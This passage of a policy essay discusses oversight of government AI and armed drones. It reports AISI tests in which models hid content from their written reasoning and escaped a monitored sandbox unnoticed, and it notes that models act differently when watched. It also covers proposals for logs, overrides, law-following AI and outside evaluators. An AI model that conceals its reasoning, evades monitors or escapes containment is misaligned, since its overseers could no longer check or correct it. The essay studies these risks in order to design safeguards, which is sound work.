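- Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested before was about six minutes.
- When researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, recent models did so better than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
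- Researchers told models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made. Earlier models had managed less than 15%.

The escape figure excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Because the researchers had asked for the escapes and the omissions, the tests show what models can do rather than how often they do it in ordinary use.

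Even so, an inspector can no longer assume that a drone's written reasoning contains the real reason for a strike. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything, it can probably also choose a target that way. The sandbox test shows that a log of actions isn't enough by itself either, at least when only an automated monitor reads it.

Investigators can still test an AI system in a way they can't test an officer. An inspector can give a stored copy of the drone's model the same radar data a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, to see what makes it fire. This method doesn't rely on the model's explanation of itself, but the system must save the exact model and all its inputs. The results could also mislead. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether somebody is monitoring them, so the inspector should make the replay look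 as much like real operation as possible.

### Proposals for government AI

Many of Forethought's ideas for government match the tools in the drone design. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests multi-party authorization, geofencing to confine them to a set area, and a limit on how much autonomous force any one person can command. It also suggests that any single centralized AI project run by the government should have sunset clauses and outside audits. For AI across government, it proposes comprehensive logs that are designated as federal records, and software that automatically reports suspicious AI behaviour to a court or a congressional committee.

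The company that supplies an AI system often can't do this checking because, according to Forethought, government contracts frequently forbid it to keep any data. The government therefore has to keep the log itself and give outsiders access. Forethought also wants more staff for the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and stronger legal protection for national security staff who report wrongdoing to Congress. It suggests adding such rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, because Congress has to pass those.

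Nobody has tested these proposals together in a government. Automatic reports could overwhelm a committee with false alarms, as alerts did at Cloudflare. Committee staff would need to know how many reports they can investigate properly, and the software would have to rank the rest.

#### AI systems that follow the law

Another proposal, law-following AI, is to train government AI systems to obey the law as well as their instructions. A drone might then refuse an order to fire on the legislature even if the order came with a valid credential. The open questions Forethought lists include which laws the systems should follow and how they would decide whether an action is likely to break one. Its report on coups adds that some steps towards a coup may be legal, and that the parties in a crisis may make contradictory legal claims.

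Law-following AI also conflicts with the purpose of an override, which is to let the commander act when AI systems wrongly refuse. If the override cancels the drones' duty to follow the law, that duty gives no protection against the commander. If the duty still applies, a drone that misreads the law could block a lawful defence. A leader who can rule by decree might also rewrite the law the drones follow.

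As a compromise, the override could set aside the drones' judgement on most legal questions but not on a short list of acts, such as attacking the legislature or helping to cancel an election. Forethought describes a minimal rule that AI systems may not help to undermine the constitutional order, but concedes that this would be hard to assess. A list of forbidden targets and places is easier to test than a general duty to obey the law, although it would miss anything its drafters hadn't thought of.

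### Practice at AI companies

AI companies also need to control access to model weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's monitoring and may be able to train away its safeguards. One protection is the two-person rule also used for missiles. In May 2025 Anthropic said its stricter security standard included two-party authorization for access to model weights.

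Outsiders have little evidence of how well such rules restrain a company's leaders, who may be able to change them. Forethought says security has to hold even against the most senior insiders. It recommends requiring several people to approve any use of a model without guardrails, or not training such models at all. It also suggests dividing development among separate teams and having several people review the code, so that nobody can secretly make a model loyal to one person.

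Anthropic has the most developed arrangement for outside review. Its update, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions.

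Those terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over this because they feared exposing trade secrets.

An early test came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. An inspector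 of a secret drone override should have the same right to disclose what was redacted and whether the findings depend on it.

The access is much weaker than a bank supervisor's, because it is voluntary and a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the two. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the new terms, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had and that METR's staff had close social ties to AI companies. A ban on vetoes doesn't answer the first objection, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement, though doing so might bring it bad publicity.

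OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessors credible partners but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

None of these evaluators is responsible for checking how a military uses a model after buying it. That would require an inspector with legal access to the military's systems.

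### Objections to limiting overrides

Officers, judges and logs could slow the response to a real attack. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes about 13 minutes to cover 200 kilometres, so a three-minute approval would leave ten minutes to respond. Something travelling at two kilometres a second would arrive in 100 seconds, before the officers had finished. For threats that fast, the drones would have to rely on conditions that the court had approved in advance. Expiry, ratification and review don't delay the initial response, so speed is a poor argument against them. Forethought writes that "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition", and prefers safeguards that don't much reduce what AI systems can do or how quickly governments adopt them.

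Limits can also drive people to workarounds that leave no record. Hospital staff borrowed logins, and FBI agents asked for phone records on sticky notes. A commander who finds the override too slow might keep a few drones permanently in maintenance mode. The armoury's count would help expose this, and a privacy regulator could compare the video leaving a camera network with the searches on record. The designer should also make the official route the quickest. Honest users who still adopt a workaround will hide it better if the only response is punishment.

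The most radical objection is that some systems should have no override at all. It is right for some actions. Let *e* be the chance each year that the agreement rule wrongly blocks an action in a real emergency, and *B* the harm an override would then prevent. Let *m* be the chance each year that someone misuses the override, and *H* the harm that would do. The override is worth having only if

*eB* > *mH*

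If *e* is 2% and *m* is 0.5%, the override is worthwhile unless misuse would do more than four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Shooting down an incoming missile could pass this test, since a refusal might lead to as many deaths as a mistake. Firing on a crowd outside the legislature fails it, because a government has other ways to handle a crowd and misuse could end democracy. Nobody knows the values of *e* and *m*, but for actions like firing on a crowd, *H* is so much larger than *B* that the answer hardly depends on them.

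Even if the drones are built without an override, anybody who can update their software can add one later, perhaps in the middle of a crisis and without any of the limits in the table. A country that wants no override for certain actions still has to control who can change the software.
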